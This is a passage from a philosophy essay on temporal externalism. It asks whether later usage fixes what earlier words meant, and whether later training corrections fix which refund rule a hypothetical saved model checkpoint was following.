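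In Jackman's retelling, an islander called Edwin believes that all flying things are "aves" and that all aves are alive. When he encounters a plane, he has to give up one of these beliefs, and which one depends on where he first sees it. If he first sees it overhead, he classes it as an ave, so when it lands he gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he classes it as something else, so when it takes off he gives up the belief that all flying things are aves. Either way, he thinks he has corrected a false belief and has meant the same thing by "ave" all along.

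Reinikainen sets out three answers to the question of what the islanders' word meant before the plane came.

One extension (the set of things a word applies to) may have been right all along. If the word always meant birds, the islanders who call the plane a bird are either making a mistake or changing the meaning without noticing. On this view, the earlier meaning doesn't depend on accidents such as where a plane comes down. But something in the islanders' earlier use would have to favour birds over flying things, and the story is built so that nothing obvious does. Timothy Williamson holds a comparable view of vague words such as "bald", and thinks our use gives them sharp boundaries in a way too chaotic for anyone to trace. Failing to find the boundary doesn't refute him, but we can't use his view to tell which of the two extensions the islanders' word had.

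Another answer, which was Wilson's own, is that the earlier word was partly indeterminate. Iikawa and Sasaki explain his view in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*. A word works within a certain range, much as a thermometer does, and planes were outside the range of the islanders' word. Hartry Field developed a version of this idea in 1973, arguing that Newton's "mass" partially denoted two quantities that later physics distinguishes, and fully denoted neither. On Field's approach, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if false on every candidate, and otherwise neither.

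Temporal externalists give the remaining answer, that later use settled what the word meant. The table compares this answer with Field's approach for three sentences that Edwin might have said before he saw a plane.

| Edwin's sentence | If "ave" means bird | If "ave" means flying thing | Partly indeterminate | Settled by later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some aves are tasty | true | true | true | true |
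| Aves are found only on this island | false | false | false | false |
| All aves lay eggs | true | false | neither | true if he first meets a plane on the ground, false if in the air |

The two approaches disagree only about the eggs. Field's approach implies that the meaning of "ave" changed when the plane arrived, although none of the islanders noticed. Iikawa and Sasaki object that Field's approach also stops too many old mistakes from counting as mistakes. If someone in the sixteenth century pointed to a lump of platinum and said "this is gold", most of us want to say that he was wrong, but on Field's approach he was neither right nor wrong. Temporal externalists can say that he was wrong, but they have to accept that whether Edwin spoke truly about eggs in 1987 depends on where he first sees a plane in 1998.

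Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either approach. He also applies Field's idea where later use doesn't settle the meaning. He says that if the islanders die out before any plane arrives, their word remains indeterminate between "bird" and "flying thing".

### The war that began in 1618

The plane of 1998 can affect which descriptions of 1987 are true without changing anything that happened in 1987. The philosopher Arthur Danto drew attention in the 1960s to a large class of sentences that show how this is possible. He called them narrative sentences. They describe an earlier event by referring to a later one, as in "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who writes down everything that happens, as it happens, including what people are thinking. In May 1618 this chronicler would record that a group of Protestant nobles had thrown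 the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague. He could not record that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the truth of that description depends partly on the fighting of the next three decades. The peace of 1648 completed the facts that the description needs without changing what had happened in Prague.

Jackman compares meaning to cases of this kind, such as buying a lottery ticket that later wins. On Jackman's view, what Edwin meant in 1987 depends in the same way on what happened in 1998.

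Jackman makes this more precise with some apparatus from the logic of time. A moment is the whole state of the world at an instant, and a history is one complete course of moments from past to future. If the future is open, many histories run through the same moment. A word then has its extension relative to a moment and a history. If h₁ is the actual history and h₂ is the one in which naturalists explore the Zambezi first, then:

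extension("Grant's zebra", 1820, h₁) = the Kenyan zebras

extension("Grant's zebra", 1820, h₂) = the whole species

A word's extension is *settled* at a moment if it is the same in every history that runs through that moment. It is *determinate* in a history if that history gives the word a definite extension. In 1820 the extension of "Grant's zebra" was unsettled, because different histories running through that moment gave the word different extensions, but it was determinate in the history that actually followed. If determinism is true, however, only one history runs through 1820, so the extension was already settled then, although nobody could have known what it was.

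This helps explain what was left for Edwin to do in 1998, if what he did then made it true that he had already meant bird for years. Jackman answers that Edwin settled in 1998 that he had meant bird. Relative to the history that came about, he already meant bird in 1987, but other histories were still possible then in which he didn't.

Narrative sentences show that a description of the past can coherently depend on the future, but "Edwin meant bird" may not be a description of that kind. The people who threw officials out of a window did not do it because the war would last until 1648, so saying that they "began the Thirty Years War" does not explain what they did. But we usually expect what people mean to help explain what they say. Jackman thinks that it still can, since Edwin calls the plane an ave because he means flying thing by "ave". This looks circular, because on Jackman's account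 Edwin counts as having meant flying thing partly because he called the plane an ave. A better explanation is that he saw the plane in the air and believed that flying things were aves. He had the same belief in the history where he found the plane on the ground, so the two histories share what explains his behaviour.

### Which later changes count

Temporal externalists can't let every later change in usage determine what a word meant earlier. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex, and someone who called a boy a girl then wasn't making a mistake. Jackman therefore limits which changes can affect earlier meaning. He calls a consistent set of beliefs about a word and applications of it an equilibrium. An equilibrium is accessible to speakers if it keeps enough of their entrenched beliefs and applications, and no rival keeps significantly more. Edwin had two accessible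 equilibria, one in which aves are birds and one in which they are flying things. The modern use of "girl" was not accessible to the earlier speakers, so the word changed its meaning. Jackman admits that this sketch is "a little impressionistic", and it leaves open how many of the entrenched beliefs and applications an equilibrium must keep.

In his 2005 paper, Jackman adds that the later speakers must have changed the word's use for reasons that bear on what is true. People stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales resemble mammals in many important respects. "Zipper", by contrast, went from a brand name to a general word because the brand sold so well, not because anyone discovered something about fasteners. Only the first kind of change shows that earlier speakers were wrong. This requirement explains why the islanders should resolve the conflict between Edwin's two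 beliefs, but not why they should resolve it one way rather than the other. Jackman accepts this, and says that a change can be an improvement without being the only improvement available. Which way the islanders resolve the conflict still depends on where the plane was.

If the islanders split into two groups, and one first meets planes in the air while the other first meets them on the ground, each group has an equally good claim to say what Edwin meant. Jackman answers that a linguistic practice doesn't keep its identity through a split, so neither group can read its own usage back into Edwin's, and his word turns out to have been indeterminate. The mere possibility of a split doesn't make the word indeterminate. Philosophers often say something similar about people. A person who divided into two couldn't be identical to both of the resulting people, but it doesn't follow that people fail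 to survive an ordinary night's sleep.

The answer is consistent, but it makes meaning depend on remote facts. Suppose Edwin's neighbours see a plane in the air and settle that "ave" means flying thing. If another party of islanders had sailed away years before and found a plane on a beach, Edwin's word would have had no determinate meaning, even though nothing about him or his neighbours would have been different.

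### Branching and determinacy

Gary Ebbs accepts Continuity but rejects all three theses about use. One of his objections is that they make communities infallible. If future use can settle what a word applies to, then once that future arrives, the community's use at that time will have settled it, so a community that firmly agrees that something is gold could not be wrong.

Mark Lance and John Hawthorne illustrated a similar worry with chess. Someone can predict that players will always allow computers to play and still say, without contradiction, that players shouldn't allow it. Likewise, a claim about how people ought to use a word can't just be a summary of how they will use it.

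Jackman replies that use can determine meaning without every use being correct. He thinks of a function that takes in everything speakers do with a word, including their mistakes, and outputs the meaning that makes as many of their commitments as possible true overall. He calls this function normative because its output is a standard for how people should use the word. Suppose a community adopts the modern chemical definition of gold but never tests some samples of platinum in a vault. Its members are wrong every time they call those samples gold, even though they do so for as long as the community lasts.

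Ebbs's more serious objection is that three claims can't all be true:

- Determinacy: for every possible thing, there is a fact about whether the word applies to it.
- Branching: at any time, the use of a word is compatible with more than one meaning.
- Use determines meaning.

Adding future use doesn't remove the conflict, because Branching is just as true of future use. Another century of use may settle what to call planes but leave open what to call a robot duck. However much future use we include, it still fits several meanings. If the word nonetheless has one fully determinate meaning, something other than use must determine it, as Ebbs concludes. Williamson would deny Branching instead, and most other philosophers who write about vagueness deny Determinacy.

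Jackman tries to keep all three claims by treating Determinacy as a commitment to do something rather than a description of how things are. If he says that there are two cartons of milk in the fridge, he describes something that doesn't depend on him, whereas if he tells his wife that he will pick up some milk, he takes on a task. He thinks a commitment to Determinacy is like the second case. Speakers undertake to settle each open case that comes to their attention, to treat the answer as what their earlier words meant, and to let later speakers do the same with their words. Judges arguably take on a similar commitment when they decide cases that the law has not foreseen. Nobody can undertake to settle something that is already settled, so Jackman argues that this commitment makes sense only if later use can affect what people mean now.

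He also compares Determinacy to a rule of chess. To a player, a bishop must move diagonally, but to an observer it is a piece of wood that a careless or dishonest player could put anywhere. Likewise, speakers have to treat their words as determinate, while an observer can see that they may not be.

Jackman seems to concede more in this reply than he admits. Promising to answer every question that comes up doesn't mean that every question has an answer, and he agrees that Determinacy is implausible when one looks at a language from outside. Determinacy is then false as a description, and remains only as a goal for speakers. The reply explains why Edwin treats his word as if it had a definite meaning, but it gives no reason to think there was a fact in 1987 about whether the word covered robot ducks, if no islander ever has to decide what to call them.

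### Norms, commitments and dispositions

Other temporal externalists explain the dependence on later use differently. In *Temporal externalism*, Tanesini (2014) argues that what a speaker means depends on the norms that govern her speech, and that a community may institute those norms after she has spoken. She rejects the idea that meaning is given by the whole pattern of a word's use, including future use. As Reinikainen reads her, the norms are fully determinate and never change, but which of them is in force stays open for a time. On this view, eighteenth-century chemists brought into force a norm for "gold" that also governs what people said in 1650.

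Joseph Rouse thought in 2014 that speakers at different times need not share any definite content, only a commitment that their uses of a word answer to one another. His model is anaphora, in which a pronoun such as "she" takes its reference from an earlier word without describing anyone. Reinikainen illustrates the idea with a joke about a woman who asks her husband to buy a carton of milk and, if the shop has avocados, to get six. He comes home with six cartons of milk. Both were committed to "six" meaning the same thing whichever of them used it, although they had different things in mind. For Rouse, islanders of different generations are related in a similar way. Something is at issue between them whenever they use the word "ave", and later events can change how it looks.

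Haukioja (2020), in *Semantic burden-shifting and temporal externalism*, relies on facts about the speaker at the time. In a passage that Reinikainen quotes, he says that temporal externalism would be true of a word if a speaker were disposed to re-evaluate her own use of it on learning how her community will use it later. Speakers can have this disposition even though most never receive such information. Haukioja argues that this may be true of some words for natural kinds and some proper names. His version is the least mysterious of the three, because later use is relevant through the speaker's own readiness to go along with it. It is also the most modest, because it has to be checked for each word and each speaker.

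### Do meanings have futures?

Reinikainen thinks that later use does not settle what a word meant earlier. He takes Kripke's argument to show that no finite community could give a word a meaning that decides every possible case in advance, so meaning must develop over time as people extend their words to new things. But he sees no good argument that these later extensions determine what the words meant before, and he objects separately to each way of explaining how they could.

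Against Haukioja, Reinikainen argues that a test for the disposition might create it. To find out whether John Locke was disposed to revise his use of "gold", someone would have to tell him about the future. Reinikainen imagines a time-traveller doing this, whose sudden appearance might leave Locke too shaken to answer. Even if Locke heard the news more gently and agreed to revise his use, he might have been disposed to do so all along, or the conversation might have made him so. His answer would be the same in both cases, but only the first would support temporal externalism.

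This is a good reason to distrust the result of any such test, but Locke still either had the disposition before the visitor arrived or didn't. Reinikainen allows that he may have had it, and Haukioja claims only that some speakers could. It is less clear what the disposition would establish. If Locke was ready to go along with either future use of "gold", he was equally ready in both histories, and the difference in what he meant would still have to come entirely from what other people did after his death.

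Reinikainen argues against Tanesini and Rouse that later speakers who could never be wrong about the past would be no better off than the lone speaker, and wouldn't be applying a norm to the past. So an attempt to institute a norm retroactively must be able to fail, but it is hard to say what would count as failure, because the earlier speakers are dead and can't object. Perhaps the attempt succeeds if they would have accepted the norm and fails if they would have rejected it. But if they would have accepted it, they were arguably committed to it already, and the later speakers have only made that commitment explicit. If they would have rejected it, the natural conclusion is that the two groups mean different things.

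Reinikainen applies the point to an example from Wittgenstein. A woman asks someone to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and she says she didn't mean that sort of game. Reinikainen accepts that when she made the request, it may not have been settled whether it excluded dice. The two can discuss it afterwards and agree on what the request ruled out, but in Reinikainen's view this at most clarifies what she meant. When she insists that she meant to exclude dice all along, she may be inventing an intention she didn't have at the time.

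Iikawa and Sasaki reply with explicit conditions for natural kind words, such as "oxygen". Roughly, a later theory fixes what an earlier word referred to if two conditions hold. Earlier speakers must have described the thing partly in ways that the later theory accepts and can explain, and exactly one kind of thing must fit the later theory's account of what underlies those descriptions. Antoine Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids, but he still referred to oxygen because he also described it by the experiments that produce it, and modern chemistry explains those experiments.

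Under these conditions, later speakers can fail in two ways. Their theory may be false or may not pick out a single kind, or they may be wrong about the earlier speakers. For example, if Lavoisier's experiment could not have isolated oxygen, modern chemists who say he was referring to oxygen are mistaken, whatever they intend.

That does answer the demand for failure conditions, but it allows only for mistakes about gases and about what Lavoisier did, which chemists and historians can discover through ordinary research. Temporal externalism matters most where two possible later theories would both meet the conditions, and Iikawa and Sasaki don't explain what would make choosing one of them a failure in those cases.

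Reinikainen's last objection is that retroactive legislation would never change anything. Suppose that a community decides in 1750 that "gold" in 1650 meant gold alone. Someone looking back from 1850 will say that it meant gold alone in 1650, in 1700 and in 1749. If so, the meaning didn't change between 1650 and 1750, and it is unclear what the decision achieved.

Jackman's distinction between settling and changing seems to answer this objection. It is true that the Thirty Years War began in 1618 because of what happened afterwards, but the peace of 1648 didn't make a previously false description of 1618 true. A temporal externalist can likewise say that the meaning never changed, and that it would have been different all along if people had decided differently in 1750. The objection is a bigger problem for Tanesini, because she holds that meanings are fully determinate and that people institute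 them later. Reinikainen grants, though, that she can probably escape it by distinguishing what a norm requires from whether it is in force.

He is left with a question from the social theorist Stephen Turner. Once we have described what people said, what they found out later and how they then agreed to use the word, what does it add to say that the earlier word really had the later meaning? Iikawa and Sasaki answer that it lets us judge whether earlier speakers referred to anything, and whether what they said was true. For example, nineteenth-century physicists wrote about the ether that was supposed to carry light, and we need later physics to tell whether they were writing about something real. This is a fair answer if the aim is to assess what people said, but it doesn't help explain why they said it, which was Turner's concern.

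### Each application as a fresh step

Temporal externalists and their critics mostly agree that a word has an extension, but disagree about when the facts that fix it occur. In 1997 the sociologist David Bloor rejected their shared assumption in favour of what he called meaning finitism, the view that "we create meaning as we move from case to case". According to Bloor, a word's past use doesn't determine whether it applies to the next thing people meet. Logically, they could count anything as another case of the same kind. In practice, their choices are limited by their instincts, senses, training and purposes, and by how they expect others to react.

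A finitist holds that, before the plane arrived, there was no fact about whether "ave" applied to planes. When Edwin called the plane an ave, he took a new step, which had ordinary causes and gave the islanders a new example to follow. A temporal externalist agrees that earlier use had left the question open, but adds that Edwin's step settles what he meant in 1987. A finitist has no reason to add this, because if Edwin's remark doesn't even settle what to call the next plane, it can hardly settle what he meant eleven years earlier.

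Finitism also goes further than partial indeterminacy. On Field's approach, "ave" already applied to every gull the islanders had yet to see, and only unusual things like planes were left open. On Bloor's, even whether the word applies to the next gull is open in principle, although every islander will call it an ave without hesitation. This makes it hard to explain how anyone could misuse the word. If anything may count as the same again, a mistake seems to be just a use that other people refuse to accept.

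Reinikainen agrees with Bloor that no word's extension is fixed for every possible case, but he hopes for a position between finitism and complete determinacy. The island example suggests that such a position would have to account for two facts about the islanders. Before any plane arrived, they would have called the next gull an ave wherever they came across it. It was also already true in 1987 that what they would call a plane depended on whether they first saw it in the air or on the ground.

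## Does that argument carry over to a trained model?

Checkpoint A is in much the same position as the islanders before the plane came. Its 1,000 items of feedback fit the receipt rule and the amount rule equally well, and later events could favour either. A temporal externalist might hold that the 50 corrections in each history settle which rule A had been tracking all along. The argument against this uses the same branching pair:

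1. Checkpoint A, and everything that happened before the developers saved it, are the same in both histories.
2. If the later corrections fixed which rule A tracked, then A tracked the receipt rule in one history and the amount rule in the other.
3. What a system tracks at a time depends only on how things are at that time and how they were before it.
4. Therefore the later corrections did not fix which rule A tracked.

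The argument about gold ran in the opposite direction, from the judgement that seventeenth-century speakers meant different things in the two histories to the conclusion that later use matters. That judgement relied on Continuity, our habit of reporting what earlier people said in our own words. The habit is weaker when we describe a checkpoint. A historian's word "gold" descends from the alchemist's, but the trainers did not learn the word "refund" from A. Developers can also load A and give it a $250 request, whereas the historian has to translate the alchemist as best she can.

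### Which premise a temporal externalist denies

The claim that A is the same in both histories is more secure here than it was for gold, because developers can copy A's file and apply one set of corrections to each copy, whereas nobody can replay the eighteenth century with more platinum. The claim could still fail if the trainers had wanted receipts to decide the matter from the start in only one history, since the two histories would then have differed before the developers saved A. So the example has to stipulate that the trainers had not yet thought about expensive requests with receipts.

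Trained models are easy to copy, which raises a difficulty for Jackman's view that a practice does not keep its identity through a split. If developers train one copy of A towards receipts and another towards amounts, then on this view neither copy's later rule can settle which rule A was following. Whether A had tracked the receipt rule would therefore depend on whether someone elsewhere had trained a second copy towards amounts.

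If the corrections help fix A's rule, they fix different rules in the two histories. Suppose A firmly refuses every $250 request with a receipt. A temporal externalist could say that the corrections confirm A's rule in the amount history and replace it in the receipt history. A would then have followed the amount rule in both histories, but its own habits would have fixed that rule, without help from the corrections.

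The remaining premise is about time, and temporal externalists deny it. They have some reason to, since many true descriptions of the past depend on what came later. But the premise is much harder to deny on one reading of "tracks" than on another.

### Explaining an output and being answerable for it

On Monday, A refuses a $250 request with a receipt. On Tuesday, the trainers begin one of the two histories. The text of the request and A's parameters explain the refusal, along with a random number if the model samples its answers. All of these were in place on Monday, so nothing the trainers do on Tuesday is part of the explanation. A model might refuse because it has read that the shop plans to adopt the amount rule, but then the text it read explains the refusal, even if the shop later drops the plan.

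If the tracked rule has to explain A's outputs, the premise about time is about as secure as the principle that causes come before their effects. On this reading, even A's past is irrelevant to which rule it was following. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), an overview of what it means for a network to represent something, recounts Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, a creature physically and functionally indistinguishable from an ordinary person but without the person's history. Similarly, suppose a disk fault by chance wrote exactly the numbers in A's file. The resulting model would refuse the same requests as A, and the same features of its parameters would explain why.

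In a footnote, Reinikainen distinguishes two senses in which a rule can govern what someone does. Jones may be guided by addition, which requires some mental access to it, or his answers may be assessable by addition, whatever he thinks. Tracking a rule does not require mental access, but a similar distinction applies to A. A rule might explain A's refusal, or A might be answerable to the rule, meaning that the refusal really is subject to it and is a failure if it breaks the rule.

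What someone is answerable to can depend on later events. A tenant signs a lease in January at a rent that a surveyor will set in March. In January she already owes whatever the surveyor will decide, although neither party knows the sum. So the premise about time is contestable if "tracks" means "is answerable to". But the surveyor's decision binds the tenant only because she signed the lease in January. If A is answerable to a decision that the shop makes later, we can ask what earlier event binds A to that decision, as signing bound the tenant.

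Jackman thinks later use can settle an earlier meaning only if it keeps enough of what speakers were already committed to, including what they were disposed to say. If A firmly refuses expensive requests with receipts, the receipt rule fails that condition, so the corrections in the receipt history change A's rule instead of settling what it was. Both rules remain open only if A's habits are mixed. Suppose A approves 60% of $250 requests with a receipt and 50% of $40 requests without one. In the receipt history, a temporal externalist would say that A had been following the receipt rule. But someone who used that rule to predict A's answers would expect it to approve every $250 request with a receipt, and would be wrong for 40% of them. So on this view, later corrections can apparently settle A's rule only where no rule explains what A does.

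### What training anchors

Several philosophers have proposed theories of what makes a trained system's outputs about anything. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit. It gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550 on a scale of 1 to 1,000, and the bank turns her down. The bank can show her a diagram of the network, with its ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 connections, but nothing in the diagram explains why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness.

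The training history is more helpful. The programmers took millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted SmartCredit until its scores came close to the assessors'. With other training data, the same network could have ended up judging people's politics or guessing their favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of this causal history. They adapt Kripke's account of names, in which an early event attaches a name to its bearer and later speakers preserve the link. They aim to remove assumptions from such accounts that fit only human speakers.

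On this proposal, later training does not change what an earlier output was about. If the bank retrains SmartCredit next year to judge people's politics, that does not make Lucie's score of 550 a political score. Later training may preserve the anchor for later versions of the program or give them a new one. The same goes for A, whose anchor, if it has one, lies in the first 1,000 items of feedback.

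It is less clear what that feedback anchors A's approvals to, because every request the trainers wanted approved had a receipt and was under $100. This is similar to the old puzzle about naming things by pointing at them, since someone who points at a zebra also points at a mammal and a striped thing. The namer's intentions usually help, and the trainers' reasons could help here. If the trainers looked for a receipt each time and ignored the price, they arguably anchored approval to receipts. If they approved requests that looked fine, without any view about what made them fine, they anchored approval to nothing more specific than looking fine to them.

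Even a clear anchor would not show which rule A tracks. Lucie also wants to know whether her SmartCredit score came from her income, her late payments or the fans of French film she follows. The bank can find each item in the input, but cannot tell her how the program weighed it. Knowing that the score is about creditworthiness doesn't answer her question. Likewise, A's approvals might mean "this request qualifies for a refund" in both histories even if A decides by the amount.

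### What training selected for

Another family of theories looks at why a system has its current parts and habits. In *Proper functions*, Millikan defines an item's function, roughly, as something its ancestors did that helps explain why the item exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, and so their owners survived to have offspring. Her definition also covers learned behaviour, customs, words and artefacts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that conditions of this kind are broadly compatible with AI systems having representations.

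Millikan used the idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give her reply to someone who proposes a "quoverfly" rule instead, which differs only for a small range of speeds that no hoverfly has ever met. Although the quoverfly rule fits every past success, no hoverfly caught a female because its behaviour fitted that rule, so following it is not among the hoverfly's biological purposes. In the same way, Jones's biological purposes do not include following quus.

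This works well against exotic alternatives, such as a rule that matches the receipt rule until the ten-thousandth request and then reverses it, because such a rule explains none of the rewards in A's log. It helps less in choosing between receipts and amounts, because both are ordinary features that might have explained the rewards. The philosopher Derek Ball quotes a remark of Field's about a real case of this kind in science, that of mass and weight. Mass and weight go together almost perfectly at the surface of the earth, so there was little in how people used the relevant word before Newton that could have settled which they meant.

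The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a child's toy containing balls of several sizes, which fall through layers of ever smaller holes until only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. To apply this to A, we need to know what the rewards depended on. If the trainers checked for a receipt and would have rejected a $40 approval without one, they were selecting for receipts, even though every approval they rewarded was also under $100. This was true of the trainers before anyone saved A, whether or not a $40 request without a receipt ever arrived. If they had no view about such requests, selection did not separate having a receipt from being under $100 either.

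*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to real training. The history that stabilised a model's dispositions determines what its task is. Pretraining updates a model according to how probable each word is given the words before it, so a base model's task is to produce probable continuations. When people rate answers for helpfulness or honesty, training tends to select against bad answers because they are unhelpful or dishonest, which gives the model a different task.

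Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the most developed account of this kind for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Their 2026 summary of the finished paper sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Preference training can give a model an ultimate function that depends on the world. If raters reward true answers, the model acquires the function of producing true answers, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as a prey animal's alarm has the function of detecting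 predators even if most alarms are false.

This allows A's function to differ from its habits. Suppose the trainers rewarded approvals because of the receipt, but A came to rely on the amount, which always went along with it. A's amount-detecting state then survived training because it led A to approve requests with receipts. Teleological theorists have argued for decades over a similar case, whether a toad's visual state represents flies or just small, dark, moving things. If they say it represents flies, they should probably also say that A had the function of approving requests with receipts, and that its refusal of a $250 request with a receipt was an error. The receipt rule would then be the standard for A's answers even though A was tracking the amount rule, and this would depend entirely on past facts.

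On this account, later training cannot give a state in A such a function, because a state gets its function from selection that has already happened, and the corrections select states only in A's successors. Similarly, feathers probably kept animals warm before any feathered animal flew. Flight may have become a function of feathers later, but that does not make it a function of the first ones.

Later judgements could still matter if A's function was to give whatever answer the trainers would go on to approve. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's annotations of the model's outputs. If so, A may have had this function, which also fits all 1,000 items. An answer to a $250 request would then succeed or fail depending on a later judgement, much as a weather forecast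 does depending on the next day's weather.

But the function would be the same in both histories, just as a forecaster has the same job whether or not it rains. A's training also probably didn't give it a function that concerns decisions so far in the future. The trainers judged each answer soon after A's predecessors produced it, by their standards at the time, so the training didn't select for agreement with what they would decide months later.

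Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's training is so unlike a human life that the model's contents may not match human concepts. A might have relied on a feature that tends to occur with both receipts and low prices, such as being a short message with an attachment. Then neither history would end with the right description of A.

### Asking the frozen checkpoint

On Haukioja's account, later use matters because the earlier speaker is disposed to go along with it, even if that means retracting what she has said. He calls such dispositions "burden-shifting".

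Developers can test a checkpoint for them, which nobody can now do with John Locke. Suppose A can read instructions as well as refund requests. The developers load A and give it a $250 request with a receipt and a $40 request without one, and it refuses both. In the same conversation, they tell it that the shop has settled the question and that receipts have always been what counts. They ask whether its two decisions were right, then give it some new requests. Then they start again from the same file and the same two refusals, but this time they tell it that the amount has always been what counts.

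A checkpoint that defers to the shop should withdraw the first refusal if told that the rule concerns receipts, or the second if told that it concerns amounts, and then apply that rule to the new requests. Both refusals are needed so that either clarification conflicts with something A has done, because standing by a decision the shop agrees with takes no deference.

Language models often agree with whatever they read last, so the developers need comparisons. They could have a customer announce the rule instead of the shop, or make the rule absurd, such as approving only requests that arrive on a Tuesday. They could also say that the receipt rule starts today, in which case a deferential model should apply it to new requests and let the old refusals stand. If A takes back its refusals in all these cases, it is merely agreeable, and there is little reason to think it was deferring to the shop.

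Reinikainen's worry that a test might create the disposition it is looking for is weaker here than it was with Locke, because the prompt doesn't change A's parameters and the developers can start from the same file as often as they like. But Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning from a prompt as genuine learning, and think it can give a model a function that lasts only as long as the conversation. The clarification may therefore make A a temporary follower of the receipt rule, when beforehand A was only ready to become one.

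Suppose that A passes, and accepts either clarification from the shop. Its readiness can be written as a function D from rulings to rules:

D(the shop settles on receipts) = the receipt rule

D(the shop settles on amounts) = the amount rule

D is the same in both histories, which differ only in the ruling the shop supplies. So if A defers, it was already disposed to defer when the developers saved it. If it accepts only one of the clarifications, that is some evidence that it already leaned towards that rule. If it accepts neither, then under Haukioja's condition later corrections have no bearing on which rule it was following.

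Passing the test supports temporal externalism as an account of which rule A was answerable to, but replaces it as an account of what explained A's refusals. Haukioja and Daniel Cohnitz have defended a broader view, metainternalism, on which facts inside a speaker determine whether facts outside her bear on what her words mean. D would be a fact of that kind. A temporal externalist can add that A was answerable to whichever rule D and the actual ruling produce together, as the tenant owes whatever the surveyor decides. But A refused both requests before it had any ruling to defer to, and D together with a ruling it had never received does not explain why.

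The test also differs from what happens in the two histories. In the test, A receives a clarification that it can accept or reject, whereas the 50 corrections in the histories change the parameters of A's successors without giving A any information. Trainers could probably have pushed the model towards either rule even if A had rejected both clarifications, and they could have taught either rule to a network with random parameters. So the fact that a model can be trained towards a rule is not evidence that it defers to the people who chose the rule.

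### Could a practice bind A?

Deference alone does not seem to be enough for later corrections to settle which rule A was following. A thermostat keeps a room at whatever temperature its owner sets, but today's setting doesn't make last night's temperature an error. The tenant's lease binds her because she takes part in a practice in which signatures count. Tanesini similarly ties what a speaker means to the later practices of the speaker's own community. So on Tanesini's view, the corrections bear on A's earlier rule only if A and its trainers belong to the same community.

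There is some reason to count the model as a participant in the practice. The trainers correct it, customers act on its decisions, and it uses words it learned from people who hold one another to account. Rouse identifies a practice by how its performances are accountable to one another, and successive versions of a model might be seen as something like generations of islanders. A model that can withdraw a decision when the shop explains the policy has at least one ability that a participant needs.

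*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion. It draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that representation depends on a practice in which people give and assess reasons. It argues that a network's internal model of the world is "a representation without a practice", and that humans still determine what counts as correct. This fits a checkpoint well, even if it is not true of every language model. A new employee who decides refunds before the shop has a settled policy has agreed to do the job. She can ask what the policy is, object to the answer and go back to customers she turned away. A checkpoint is a saved file that does none of this unless someone loads it, and it keeps no memory of the conversation afterwards.

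The shop, though, clearly belongs to a practice. It makes promises to customers and is subject to the law, and A's refusals count as the shop's. A later policy decision may well be relevant to whether the shop treated a customer properly. Later events could therefore matter even if A had made no commitment, and it seems more natural to hold the shop answerable than A.

The table applies each theory to A, assuming that the trainers had no view about the middle cases unless it states otherwise.

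| Theory | What fixes the rule | Do later corrections matter? | Verdict on checkpoint A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking as explanation | What A is disposed to do | No | The rule that explains its answers, or none if they are mixed. The same in both histories. |
| Anchoring by training | The property to which earlier training tied the output | Only for later versions | Unsettled between receipts and amounts. Receipts, if the trainers went by receipts. |
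| Selection history | What earlier rewards depended on | Only for later versions | No settled function. If the trainers selected for receipts, approving requests with receipts, even if A went by the amount. |
| Partial indeterminacy | Use so far | They change the rule | Partly each rule, if A's habits fit both. |
| Future-use thesis | Past, present and later use | Yes, if A's habits leave both rules open | Receipt rule in one history, amount rule in the other. Neither, if developers train copies both ways. |
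| Retroactive norms | A norm that A's community later brings into force | Yes, if A belongs to the community | Receipt rule in one history, amount rule in the other. |
| Deference | A's readiness to accept later rulings | Yes, if A would accept either ruling | The same readiness in both histories. At most, A is answerable to the rule that its own history supplies. |

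## Can a later clarification make an earlier output a mistake?

Whatever explains A's refusals, the shop can still ask whether they were right. The answer depends on the standard used to judge them, which the shop can change after A has refused.

Suppose that when the developers saved A, the shop's short written policy was to approve refund requests under $100 with a receipt and refuse requests over $100 without one. In June the managers add that an emailed receipt counts as a receipt, and that a customer with a receipt gets a refund whatever the amount. An auditor then reviews three decisions A made in May.

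| Request in May | A's decision | Policy in May | Policy since June | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900, no receipt | approve | refuse | refuse | A broke the rule as then stated |
| $30, emailed receipt | refuse | approve, if an email counts as a receipt | approve | A broke the rule as since clarified |
| $250, paper receipt | refuse | none | approve | The decision fell in a gap that the shop has since filled |

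Approving the $900 request was a mistake by a standard that anyone could have looked up in May. Refusing the $250 request was not a mistake then, because the shop had no policy on such requests, but the same refusal would be a mistake now.

The emailed receipt is harder to judge. If "receipt" already covered emails in May, the managers only spelled out their existing policy in June, and A's refusal was a mistake when A made it. If the word didn't settle whether emails counted, the managers made a new decision in June, and this refusal also fell in a gap in the policy. The June wording doesn't show which happened, since people tend to announce clarifications and new decisions in the same way.

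### Feedback that people can reread

A reviewer's approval, like the written policy, can turn out to have been wrong. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn norms if it can't fully trust any of the feedback it gets. His main example is language. Children learn correct usage from people who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions. Correct usage could differ from what people say, how they correct each other or what grammar books contain, though all three are good evidence of it.

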